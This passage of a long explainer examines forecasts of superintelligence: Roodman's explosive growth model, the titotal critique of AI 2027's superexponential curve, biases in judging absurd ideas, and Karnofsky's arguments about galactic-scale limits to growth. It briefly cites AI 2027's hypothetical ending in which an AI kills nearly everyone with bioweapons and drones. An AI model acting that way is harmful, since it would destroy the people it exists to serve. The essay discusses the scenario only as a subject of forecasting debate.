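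He hoped randomness would make this result less extreme. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions have made history depart from any smooth curve, so he added random shocks to the model and ran it thousands of times. Nearly every run still exploded. Starting from 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance of never exploding was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

That last figure is the chance of no explosion if the model's equation is correct. Roodman notes that his calculation leaves out uncertainty about the equation, so the figure isn't suitable as a forecast. Someone with even a 1% doubt about the equation has reason to put the chance of no explosion far above 1 in 10⁶⁹.

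The equation does have a basis in economic theory, however. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology, and technology improves at a fixed rate that the model doesn't explain. Roodman found that growth usually explodes if societies can invest in technology as they invest in everything else. In his simple example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. In the first generation, investment doubles every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, which takes each input from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36. In the generation after that, output grows 49-fold.

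Solow disliked results like this. He joked that a quantity that eventually passes any limit is quite different from one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

Roodman agrees that output can't be infinite. He thinks the infinity shows that the model loses accuracy outside some range of conditions, where a factor that used to be negligible starts to matter. One candidate is the time inventions take to spread, which his equations leave out by treating innovation as a continuous process that spreads around the world instantly. An economy that grows in separate steps, like the one in his example, becomes extremely large but never infinite.

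Natural resources are another candidate. When Roodman added a stock of resources that the economy uses up, modeled output rose sharply and then collapsed. This version reproduces the long acceleration of the past without producing infinities, so he concludes that the infinities are no reason to dismiss accelerating models as a group. He expects another economic explosion if the long-run pattern continues, most plausibly through AI, but he also takes the results as a warning that the economy could crash.

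This is a good answer to the reductio, but slow recent growth is a better reason to doubt the 2047 date. Roodman reports that output since 1990 has been lower than his model would predict from earlier history. On his smooth curve, output should have grown by about 60% between 2019 and 2026, whereas growth of 3% a year gives less than 25%. The population formula's predictions also failed first for the growth rate. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that his model underestimated growth in the nineteenth century just as it has overestimated growth in the past few decades.

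### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* used the doubling version of this law. They were predicting when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their curves started in 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. The first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months. They gave this superexponential curve a probability of about 45%. (The 45 months assume that research continues at its 2024 pace. The model also allowed AI to speed up research, which brings infinity closer.)

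In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal put the year 2030 into the equation and got a negative time horizon with an imaginary part, because the curve had already passed infinity. But titotal's main objection was that the starting horizon doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity. The time to infinity is the first doubling time divided by the reduction per doubling, or 4.5/0.1, so an AI that could only manage nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as a more capable one.

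With this curve, the forecast depends little on its starting point. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten work-years, the curve reaches it in about 37 months from 15 minutes, and in about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the shorter starting horizon would add more than 13 years. When a Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the forecasters' own code, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because many of the simulated futures used other curves.

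*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in late 2025, argues that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI is rather than on the date. If today's horizon were only nanoseconds, AI would be much further back on the same curve, where doublings are slower, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time. On the forecasters' curve, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling and would be about 163 years from an infinite horizon.

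That reply works, because titotal had changed one number and held fixed another that ought to change with it. But the forecast still depends almost entirely on the current doubling time and the 10%, and there was little evidence for the 10%. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity in 90 months, compared with 30 months if each takes 15% less. The original model nevertheless used exactly 10% in every simulation of this curve.

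Past data couldn't determine the figure. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell the fits apart. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters said they liked and agreed with this part of the critique.

titotal didn't claim that the infinity refuted the curve. The critique grants that a curve can break eventually and still be a reasonable approximation for a short time, and that the forecasters switch to another method once the horizon is long enough. What titotal wanted was a reason to believe in this particular shape. In a later comment, titotal pointed out that the curve eventually takes AI from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. Computing power, training data and the number of researchers would hardly change in five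 weeks, so what would cause the improvement?

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, suggests a possible cause in the *Response*. Very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that gets better at these may improve on all long tasks at once, whereas short tasks need many separate pieces of knowledge. He admits he is relying on intuition. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what the estimates implied, they suggested the curve was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones.

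Lifland also accepts the argument, mentioned in METR's January note, that an AI could have an infinite time horizon. To support it, he imagines human programmers sped up a hundredfold. A person with only a 2% chance of completing a task would succeed about 87% of the time if they could make a hundred independent attempts and recognise a success. That is above the 80% standard, however long the task is.

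If he is right, the reductio can be used against the simpler model. An exponential curve never reaches an infinite horizon, so if people can build an AI that has one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But that acceleration could start far beyond the horizons that matter for the forecast.

An impossible result did expose a mistake in the AI 2027 model, but it came from running the model backwards. titotal found that the model had AI research in 2022 going at about 0.6 times its normal speed. The figure was meant to compare research that uses AI with research that doesn't, so a value below 1 would mean that AI had been slowing researchers down. The forecasters traced the result to a bug in their code. For the point halfway between speed-ups of 1.1 and 8.5, the code used the geometric mean of those two figures, 3.06. They had meant to take the geometric mean of only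 the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives a speed-up of 1.87.

Fixing the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. The forecasters paid titotal $500 and made other corrections, some prompted by another critic and a few their own. Together with the bug fix, these moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler of their two models. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

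But they kept the superexponential curve. Their next model made each doubling 8% easier than the last instead of 10%, and they said they should have given such curves more than 45% weight from the start. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were listing the disagreement over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. Their preferred measure, how much AI speeds up programmers, depends much less on whether growth is superexponential, but it gave similar dates, as did a third method based on revenue.

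### What an infinity rules out

A forecast that reaches infinity assumes that a growth law holds at every size. The absurd result shows that the law must fail somewhere before infinity, but not where.

The population formula's impossible result rules out little of the forecast by itself. On 12 November 2026, one day before doomsday, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, who would each have about two square metres of land. Lack of standing room therefore rules out only the last day. Biological limits rule out a few more years. About a quarter of the world's people are women of childbearing age, so even if each of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula passes that rate in 2022. It had actually failed by 1980, for reasons that nobody could have worked out from the infinity without knowing why people have children.

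Ordinary forecasts would fail the same test. After about 900 years of 1% annual growth, a population of 8.3 billion would also reach 62 trillion. That is no reason to reject a forecast of 1% growth for next year.

A growth law can also fail without growth stopping. Suppose the level that would transform the world is a thousand times the starting point, which the 40-month curve reaches in month 26. If growth stops completely in month 20, the quantity never gets there. If only the acceleration stops, and the quantity keeps doubling about every two months, as it was by then, it gets there about a month late. The law fails in both cases, and data from the first few months would rarely show which one to expect.

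A critic can learn more by asking how far the law has to hold for the forecast to come true. In the original AI 2027 model, the curve reaches a horizon of ten work-years when the doubling time has fallen from 4.5 months to less than one month. One of the forecasters thought a horizon of six weeks would be enough for a superhuman coder, and the curve reaches that when doublings still take about a month and a half. titotal asked what could drive such rapid improvement, which is much harder to answer for the ten-year threshold than for the six-week one, even though both forecasts use the same curve and reach infinity on the same date.

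## The view that the sense of absurdity misleads

A critic who extrapolates a growth law to infinity gives a reason that others can check. But many people reject superintelligence when they first hear it described, because it sounds absurd. One view is that this reaction mostly reflects how unfamiliar an idea is, and that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to what technology will do.

People who hold this view need not think superintelligence is likely, only that its seeming absurd is a bad reason to think it unlikely.

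### When the absurdity heuristic fails

The best-known account of the absurdity heuristic is *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. He gives the examples of an egg that unscrambles itself and a machine that thinks, which both seem improbable because they resemble nothing familiar. The heuristic usually works, since most objects don't fall upward, but he thinks it becomes a bias in three circumstances.

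The sense of absurdity misleads people who know the underlying laws but ignore them. A rising helium balloon looks absurd to anyone who has only seen things fall, but someone who can calculate the forces should trust the calculation. In 1913 prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for his "absurd" statement that people would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic.

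It also misleads people when more abstract evidence, such as statistics, ought to outweigh the surface impression. Yudkowsky's example is research that he took to show that extra spending on medicine does nothing for health, which people reject because medicine obviously cures. (That reading of the research is itself disputed.)

Finally, the shortcut fails when the look of ordinary life changes too much, as he thinks it does over fifty years, though deeper rules still hold. He writes that none of the twentieth century's "absurd" events broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. A commenter replied that nuclear reactions did break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as energy.

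The balloon example fits superintelligence poorly, because nobody can derive METR's trend in time horizons from a law as reliable as buoyancy. The trend is closer to the abstract evidence in the medical example, and it should count for something against a surface impression. Whether the last circumstance applies depends on the predicted date. If a forecaster expects superintelligence in 2076, today's sense of what is normal is nearly useless for judging her forecast. If she expects it by 2029, that sense is more useful, because everyday life seldom changes much in three years. She can answer that AI will cause decades' worth of change in those three years, but that is the claim in dispute.

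### When to stop examining an idea

Nobody has time to examine every strange idea. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, ran into this problem after he made fun of Neom, a Saudi development whose plans included a skyscraper he described as the length of Ireland. A reader complained, and Alexander asked himself why he could dismiss Neom as absurd when many people call AI risk absurd too.

He answers in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that every argument relies on a judgement of absurdity somewhere. If he calculated that the skyscraper would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check what construction costs in Saudi Arabia, but then he would be assuming that the Saudis aren't hiding some amazing building technology.

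In writing, he would stop at the first level where his readers agree with him. Mockery was enough for Neom because nobody was defending it, but it isn't enough when people disagree. As a young man he read a book of studies that claimed to prove extrasensory perception, looked for rebuttals, and found only sceptics who called the idea absurd.

For private thinking, Alexander offers only what he calls parts of a "mediocre answer". People can record their predictions, and if a third of the things they gave a 1% chance come true, they are dismissing ideas too early. They can reconsider an idea when someone they trust brings them facts, and occasionally check something they feel sure of. They can also ask why an idea reached them at all. A random number between one and a million needs no investigation, but a government's plan to spend $500 billion on a skyscraper needs explaining. Alexander explains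 that project, Neom, by a megalomaniac king and subjects afraid to object. He admits that this is close to Bulverism, a kind of argument he hates. C. S. Lewis used that name for explaining why opponents believe something instead of showing that they are wrong.

By these rules, a reader can't dismiss superintelligence on first hearing. Informed people disagree about it, and they discuss it partly because of measured trends. Someone who rejects the forecast should be able to explain those trends in another way.

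Keeping a record of predictions is the most useful habit on the list, because it can show people that they are wrong. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doubted that AI would get much better. One question in 2022 was whether larger models would learn to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could do. But Alexander picked these examples as Pinker's opponent, and a fair test would include all of Pinker's predictions.

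### Technologies that nobody can specify

People can also dismiss superintelligence because nobody knows how to build it. In a video for the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that predictions of AI smarter than people by 2030 are baseless. She says they rely on machines that will build smarter machines, but nobody can say exactly what operations those machines would carry out, and anyone who could would have built them already.

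Her colleague, the mathematician Häggström (2026), replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that this argument relies on no fact about AI except that the technology doesn't exist yet, so it would count equally against every future technology. If it were sound, economists would have no basis for forecasting growth, because growth comes mainly from new technology. Häggström also gives the example of Ernest Rutherford, who said on 11 September 1933 that anyone who hoped for power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and in August 1939 he and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was justified and the warning had no rational basis.

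Häggström is right about the blanket version of the argument. It applies especially poorly to AI, because developers already build systems without specifying how they operate. Those operations develop through training, and nobody could have written down beforehand how today's models write software.

Szilard's case also shows why detail still matters. In 1933 he didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. By August 1939 physicists had split uranium and detected the extra neutrons it released, so the letter had far better evidence behind it than the original idea did. A forecaster who can't describe the steps to superintelligence may be right, but should be less sure of the date. Häggström's reply removes one reason for putting the chance of superintelligence by 2030 near zero, but doesn't give a reason for putting it high.

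### How people misjudge exponential growth

Psychologists have measured two biases that might make a sound forecast seem absurd. One is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps multiplying.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people the start of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. One series was a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. It multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so five years later it should be around 22,000. In experiments like this, it was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Their estimates were worse for faster-growing series. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growth processes improved their answers.

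The bias persists even when people are paid for accurate answers. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, asked a representative sample of Americans questions about compound interest on these terms, and estimated that about a third ignored compounding completely. Someone who does this expects $100 invested at 10% a year to become $400 after 30 years, but it would become about $1,745. Showing participants a graph didn't help. People with a stronger bias had also accumulated fewer assets.

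The same mistake would make AI forecasts seem wilder than the data behind them. Suppose the time horizon starts at 16 hours and grows tenfold a year. It gains 144 hours in the first year, so someone who expects the same gain every year will predict 448 hours after three years, while the trend gives 16,000. They may call 16,000 hours ridiculous even though they accept the growth rate that produces it.

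But these experiments can't show that the growth will continue. Wagenaar and Sagaria counted an answer as right if it continued the series. A real pollution index would probably have levelled off long before 22,000, and a participant who guessed 1,000 because she expected new laws or factory closures would have scored badly for a sensible forecast. AI forecasters also calculate instead of guessing, and anyone can extend the line on METR's logarithmic plot with a ruler.

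In a follow-up on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky suspects that people picture a future with a single change, no larger than the biggest they have lived through, rather than extending the past in a straight line. He compares this to how people who live on flood plains treat the small floods they remember as the worst that can happen. The real future brings many changes at once, and he thinks most people could not accept even three absurdities together.

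### How people judge arguments they disbelieve

The other bias is belief bias, in which people judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, gave students short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises, which they were to assume were true. One argument ran roughly as follows: no nutritional things are inexpensive; some vitamin tablets are inexpensive; therefore some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. The argument is valid, but the conclusion is hard to believe. Averaged over three experiments, the students accepted these shares of the arguments:

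| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% |

The students rejected 44% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 90% of the invalid ones. A person who finds superintelligence absurd may therefore reject a sound argument for it and feel sure she has found a flaw. At these rates, her rejection is weak evidence of a flaw, because she would be only about twice as likely to reject an invalid argument as a valid one.

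When the students already believed a conclusion, they accepted nearly three quarters of the invalid arguments for it, and were only 1.25 times as likely to accept a valid argument as an invalid one. When they disbelieved the conclusion, they were 5.6 times as likely to accept a valid argument. If anything similar holds for AI, which nobody seems to have tested, a sceptic's change of mind is much better evidence that an argument is valid than an enthusiast's agreement. Psychologists dispute why the rates differ. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs* that believable conclusions make people readier to answer "valid" without changing how well they reason.

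A bigger obstacle to applying the result is that the students had to assume the premises were true, whereas people who hear a forecast don't. A valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise, so someone with good reason to disbelieve the conclusion also has good reason to doubt a premise. The experiment therefore counts against someone who accepts every premise and still denies that superintelligence follows, but not against someone who doubts that the trend will last.

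### Absurd ideas that came true

Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that, over the last few centuries, people who dismissed ideas as absurd did worse at predicting the future than they would have by saying "I don't know". His evidence is that so much of what happened would have seemed absurd beforehand.

A commenter under his post objected that this sample is biased, because the things that seemed absurd in 1900 and then happened are famous, while most of the absurd predictions that failed are forgotten. To find out how well the sense of absurdity worked, someone would have to judge every prediction from 1900, including the ones that failed. The commenter thought the sense of absurdity would prove somewhat better than professing ignorance.

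Another comment on the post suggests a way to measure how much harm such dismissals do. Suppose ten predictions sound absurd and one of them comes true. The table shows the probability that different people would have given to all ten outcomes combined, where higher is better.

| Probability given to each prediction | Combined probability of the actual results |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
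| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |

Someone who takes "absurd" to mean a 1% chance is overconfident here, but still does about nine times better than someone who says "I don't know". Someone who takes it to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance does about ten times worse than the person who says "I don't know". Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on what probability people have in mind when they call something absurd, and on how often such things happen.

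Someone can also expect an absurd future and doubt every absurd forecast. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagines about a thousand upheavals that people can foresee today, of which ten or twenty will happen in the next hundred years. Some upheavals are nearly certain to happen, but each has only a 1% or 2% chance. The general strangeness of the future would justify no more than that for superintelligence. A higher estimate would require specific evidence, such as METR's measurements.

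### The appeal of extreme ideas

Even if some people reject a true idea because it is unfamiliar, others can be drawn to a false one by excitement. Cegłowski argued this in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, to which MIRI responded.

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems irrefutable. A sensible person would still notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and would conclude that they belong to a cult. He compares the idea of superintelligence to a religion, pointing to its godlike machine, promise of immortality, urgent need to act and need for money. He says the idea also flatters programmers by making their work the most important in the world, and that enthusiasts gain credibility with one another by having more outlandish ideas.

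He also compares worry about AI to string theory, as something enjoyable to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time. That complaint is much weaker now that METR measures how long a task AI can complete and how much it speeds up research, since either measurement could have contradicted the forecasters. The later steps, from automated research to a transformed world, still mostly can't be tested by experiment.

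Pinker makes a related case about stories of AI doom. In September 2026, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, he called most of them "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. Two months later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, he began with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He places it in a whole literature of annihilation, along with a story in which nerve-gas factories too small to see spring from every square metre of the Earth, and one by Yudkowsky in which tiny machines spread through the atmosphere and into people's blood.

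In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker had already blamed such conclusions on a "bad epistemic habit" of starting from a couple of assumptions and adding "one dubious assumption after another". Each step may look reasonable to someone enjoying the story.

Besides explaining how believers think, Pinker argues against the claim itself. He lists six things that would all have to happen for AI to kill everyone, and calculates that each would need a probability of about 82% for the total to reach 30%, near the top of Alexander's range. Readers can check whether all six steps are necessary and how likely each one is. But the argument is mostly about extinction. Only one of the steps is the arrival of a superhuman AI, so a reader could accept Pinker's doubts about the other five and still expect superintelligence soon.

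### Explaining a belief and testing it

Each side can now explain why the other is wrong without discussing AI. Believers can say that sceptics can't grasp exponential growth, and sceptics can say that believers have found a substitute for religion. Both explanations could be true whether superintelligence arrives in 2029 or never.

MIRI's reply to Cegłowski gives a good test for arguments like these, which is whether they work better against false claims than against true ones. Mockery works equally well on a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 5 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 4, whereas showing that a claim implies 0 = 1 works only against the first. Stories about bias often fail this test. The idea of a godlike machine would attract followers and strike people as absurd whether or not anyone could build one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the story should hardly change anyone's estimate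 of the probability that such a machine can be built.

Such stories matter more to people who can't judge the arguments and have to rely on other people's opinions. Cegłowski counts himself among them, and cites Alexander's own experience of finding one crackpot history after another convincing until he noticed that they contradicted each other. When people like this find an argument persuasive, that is little evidence that it is good, so they have reason to ask who believes it and whether those believers would believe it anyway.

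Cegłowski's explanation of their motives also needs evidence. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes a different explanation, the popular story that AI companies warn of catastrophe to raise their share prices or get rivals banned. He replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is good evidence against the financial explanation but not against Cegłowski's, since academics can also find an idea exciting and the survey question was about danger rather than dates.

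The authors of *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* would keep the two tasks apart.

Palladium's 2026 essay asks why so many people expect technology to destroy civilisation, when it never has. It looks for a common pattern in how such fears spread, but accepts that readers should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

Bias probably does the most harm inside the forecasts, where forecasters have little data for some estimates, such as how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes or how long a horizon AI needs to automate coding. Forecasters may choose figures that make superintelligence arrive sooner if they find it thrilling, or later if they find it absurd. This is a good reason to rerun a forecast with the other side's numbers. A forecaster's motives may explain her choice of figures, but only evidence about AI can show which figures are more accurate.

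## The view that every alternative future is also strange

Holden Karnofsky argues that the world can't keep changing at about its present pace in the long run. People who reject superintelligence as too strange usually have that more ordinary future in mind. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he published the argument in 2021, and now works at Anthropic. For years he doubted that this century could be the most important in history, mainly because the idea sounded too wild, but he came to think that every other view of humanity's future is wild too.

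### The timeline of the galaxy

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky draws a timeline of the galaxy, which is more than 13 billion years old and appears to have no other civilisations. He thinks advanced AI could cause an explosion in productivity this century, after which people or their digital descendants could settle other stars. At the speed of one of today's fast spacecraft, they would reach the edge of the galaxy in about 1.4 billion years, and he expects it to take far less. If he is right, people alive today are among the first of an enormous number who will ever live.

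Someone more cautious might expect all this to take 500 years, or 100,000 years with several collapses of civilisation on the way. Karnofsky replies that the difference doesn't show on his timeline, which fits 15 billion years into 1,500 pixels. Each pixel covers ten million years, so a delay of 100,000 years moves the start of settlement by a hundredth of a pixel. The cautious forecaster still has to believe that she is among the galaxy's earliest intelligent life.

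She can avoid that conclusion by denying that anyone from Earth will ever settle the galaxy. Karnofsky lists ways this could turn out to be true:

- Settling other planets may be impossible.
- People may be able to do it but never choose to, or may stop one another.
- Settlements may not last.
- Humanity may destroy itself first, without leaving behind an AI that spreads instead.
- Another species may get there before us, or may already be here and hiding.
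- Our world may be a dream or a simulation.

He gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but says he would feel "very weird" calling them overwhelmingly likely. To rule out settlement, someone would have to be very confident about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over many thousands of years.

This is the weakest step, because several modest obstacles can add up to a large one. If seven independent obstacles each had a 10% chance of preventing settlement, the chance that at least one did would be 52%, close to Karnofsky's figure. At 25% each, it would be 87%. A sceptic could therefore be fairly sure that settlement will never happen, even without being sure that any particular obstacle will prevent it.

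Karnofsky answers that an Earth-bound future would also be odd, because the galaxy is empty and yet seems possible to settle. He would have found it less surprising to live in a crowded galaxy, or in a world where space travel and computers seemed out of reach. He thinks the best explanation for the emptiness is that intelligent life hardly ever arises, which would mean humanity has already taken the hardest steps. If astronomers found signs of intelligent life elsewhere, he would become much more doubtful that humans will settle the galaxy, since whatever had kept those species from spreading would probably stop us too.

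### Why steady growth has to end

The timeline covers billions of years, but Karnofsky also has a calculation about the next few thousand. For the first 99% of human history the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him. Growth of a few percent a year began only about two centuries ago. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, asks how long it could last at 2%, a rate at which the economy doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years the economy would have grown by a factor of

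1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

A generous estimate of the galaxy's mass, with every atom counted as hydrogen, gives about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Nobody could bring in matter from another large galaxy within 8,200 years, even at the speed of light. Our species is roughly 200,000 years old, so that period would add only about 4% to its history.

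The table shows how long other growth rates would take to multiply the economy by the same factor.

| Growth of the world economy | Time to grow 3 × 10⁷⁰-fold |
|---|---|
| 1.2% a year | 13,600 years |
| 2% a year | 8,200 years |
| Doubling every 15 years | 3,500 years |
| Doubling every year | 234 years |
| Doubling every month | 20 years |

Slower growth only delays the point at which the economy runs into its limits, and explosive growth would end quickly. Karnofsky applies this to growth models that reach infinity, such as Roodman's, and suggests reading the infinity as the fastest growth possible before the economy hits those limits.

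The obvious objection is that economic value need not use up atoms. The economist Bryan Caplan raised it in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), replying to the Robin Hanson calculation that Karnofsky later adapted. Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and a very good virtual reality machine, in which that person is a god. A single experience might be worth more than everything people produce today.

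Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, grants that this is possible and works out how good the experiences would have to be. He imagines a second so blissful that it is worth a year of today's world output, then a whole year of such seconds, then as many people living such a year as there are atoms in the galaxy. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (He gives 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) About 1,200 years later, each person's year would have to be some 20 billion times better than that.

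He agreed, in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *This Can't Go On*, that the comparison with atoms is an intuition pump and not an airtight argument. One commenter called the comparison poor physics because the real limit is how much information a region of space can hold. But that limit is about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits for the galaxy, according to an estimate in the same discussion, and an economy that started with a single bit and grew by 2% a year would reach it in about 12,400 years.

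Sandberg and Manheim (2021) give a more careful argument in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually exceeds cubic growth. They calculate that even if people turned the whole mass of the galaxy into human beings, each producing 10¹⁰⁰ dollars of value a year, growth over 100,000 years would average only 0.3% a year. The date of the limit is uncertain, but 2% annual growth can't be normal for a civilisation that lasts hundreds of thousands of years.

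### Where computing power runs out

Computing has been growing much faster than the economy, so it would reach its limits sooner. In 2000 the MIT physicist Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the most that any one-kilogram computer could do. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system with a given amount of energy to change from one distinguishable state to another. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

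2E / (πħ) operations per second

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, E = mc² would give it 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Computers in 2000 managed about 10¹⁰. The gap is 40 orders of magnitude, or about 133 doublings. Moore's law, in Lloyd's broad version, has computers doubling in speed and memory every two years, which would close the gap in about 250 years.

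Lloyd thought it "highly unlikely" that the trend would last that long. His ultimate laptop would run at a billion degrees and look like "a small piece of the Big Bang". Building bigger computers wouldn't extend the trend by much. A million-tonne machine could do a billion times as much as the laptop, but a billion is only 30 doublings, so the trend would last another 60 years.

The pace of computing that people now consider normal is therefore temporary too. But Lloyd's limit is no reason to expect AI progress to stop soon, since a thousandfold increase in computing power would use up only three of the 40 orders of magnitude. Engineering and money will probably constrain AI long before quantum mechanics does.

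### From millennia to this decade

The next ten years could be ordinary despite these limits. Growth of 2% a year for a decade makes the economy about 22% larger, which doesn't require an implausible amount of economic value per atom.

Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as the main ways steady growth could end, but allows that it could end in another way. A commenter on the Forum objected that predicting the economy will get much bigger, get much smaller, stay about the same or do something else "covers just about every possibility", so the prediction can hardly be evidence for any of them.

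Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to steady growth for the next 10,000 years, 48% to growth that fades or ends in collapse, and 2% to an explosion at some point. Karnofsky then persuades her to rule out steady growth. She should divide its 50% between the other two in proportion to their probabilities, which gives 96% to fading or collapse and 4% to an explosion. An explosion is now twice as likely as before, but still 24 times less likely than fading or collapse. If it is equally likely to come in any of the next thousand decades, the chance that it comes in this one is 1 in 25,000.

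In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers an objection close to MacAskill's. The objection assumes a very long future, and so puts the chance that this century is the most important below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky replies that humanity is at the very beginning of any such future. If humanity will probably start to settle the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that a given one of those centuries is the decisive one is about 1 in 1,000.

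That is an increase of at least ten-thousandfold, and it comes from the strangeness of our position alone. But to get from 1 in 1,000 to his estimate of 15% to 30%, he needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of between about 180 and 430. He acknowledges that a burden of proof remains, and much of the evidence he offers to meet it concerns AI. For example, he cites an Open Philanthropy report's estimates of an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, which are based mostly on how recently people began trying to build it and how fast their effort has grown. Accepting those figures doesn't require any opinion about the galaxy.

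Some readers told Karnofsky that events a few thousand years away were too distant to concern them. Karnofsky answers in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that a few thousand years is short compared with the billions that life has existed, and that people imagine the recent past as more stable than it was. This is a reasonable answer to someone who assumes that the present pace of change is permanent. It helps much less in deciding whether superintelligence will arrive in 2029 or 2129, because the two dates are almost indistinguishable on a scale of billions of years.

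### Growth that fades

Steady growth could also end by slowing down. The philosopher Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, accepts the physical limits and cites Lloyd's calculation, but thinks the chance that the growth rate has already peaked is too large to ignore, without claiming that it probably has. The world economy grew by around 6% in 1965. It has since doubled three times and now grows by about 3% a year. Slower population growth accounts for about one percentage point of that fall. Vinding writes that three doublings had always brought faster growth before, apart from rare fluctuations. This break in the pattern weakens the case for counting history in doublings, as Hanson does, and expecting another acceleration.

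Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, adds that most long-range forecasts by economists show growth declining. He also points out that many machines are already close to their physical limits. Electric motors are about 90% efficient, so even a superintelligence could improve their efficiency by at most about a ninth. Supercomputers fell behind their old trend after about 2013. By 2021 the 500 fastest machines combined were slower than the single fastest would have been had the trend continued.

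In 2021, when people cited the rapid growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs, he could answer that this growth seemed to have stopped after 2018. That answer no longer works, because the computing power used has since grown enormously. The limit on motor efficiency is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because an economy can grow by making new things as well as by making old machines more efficient.

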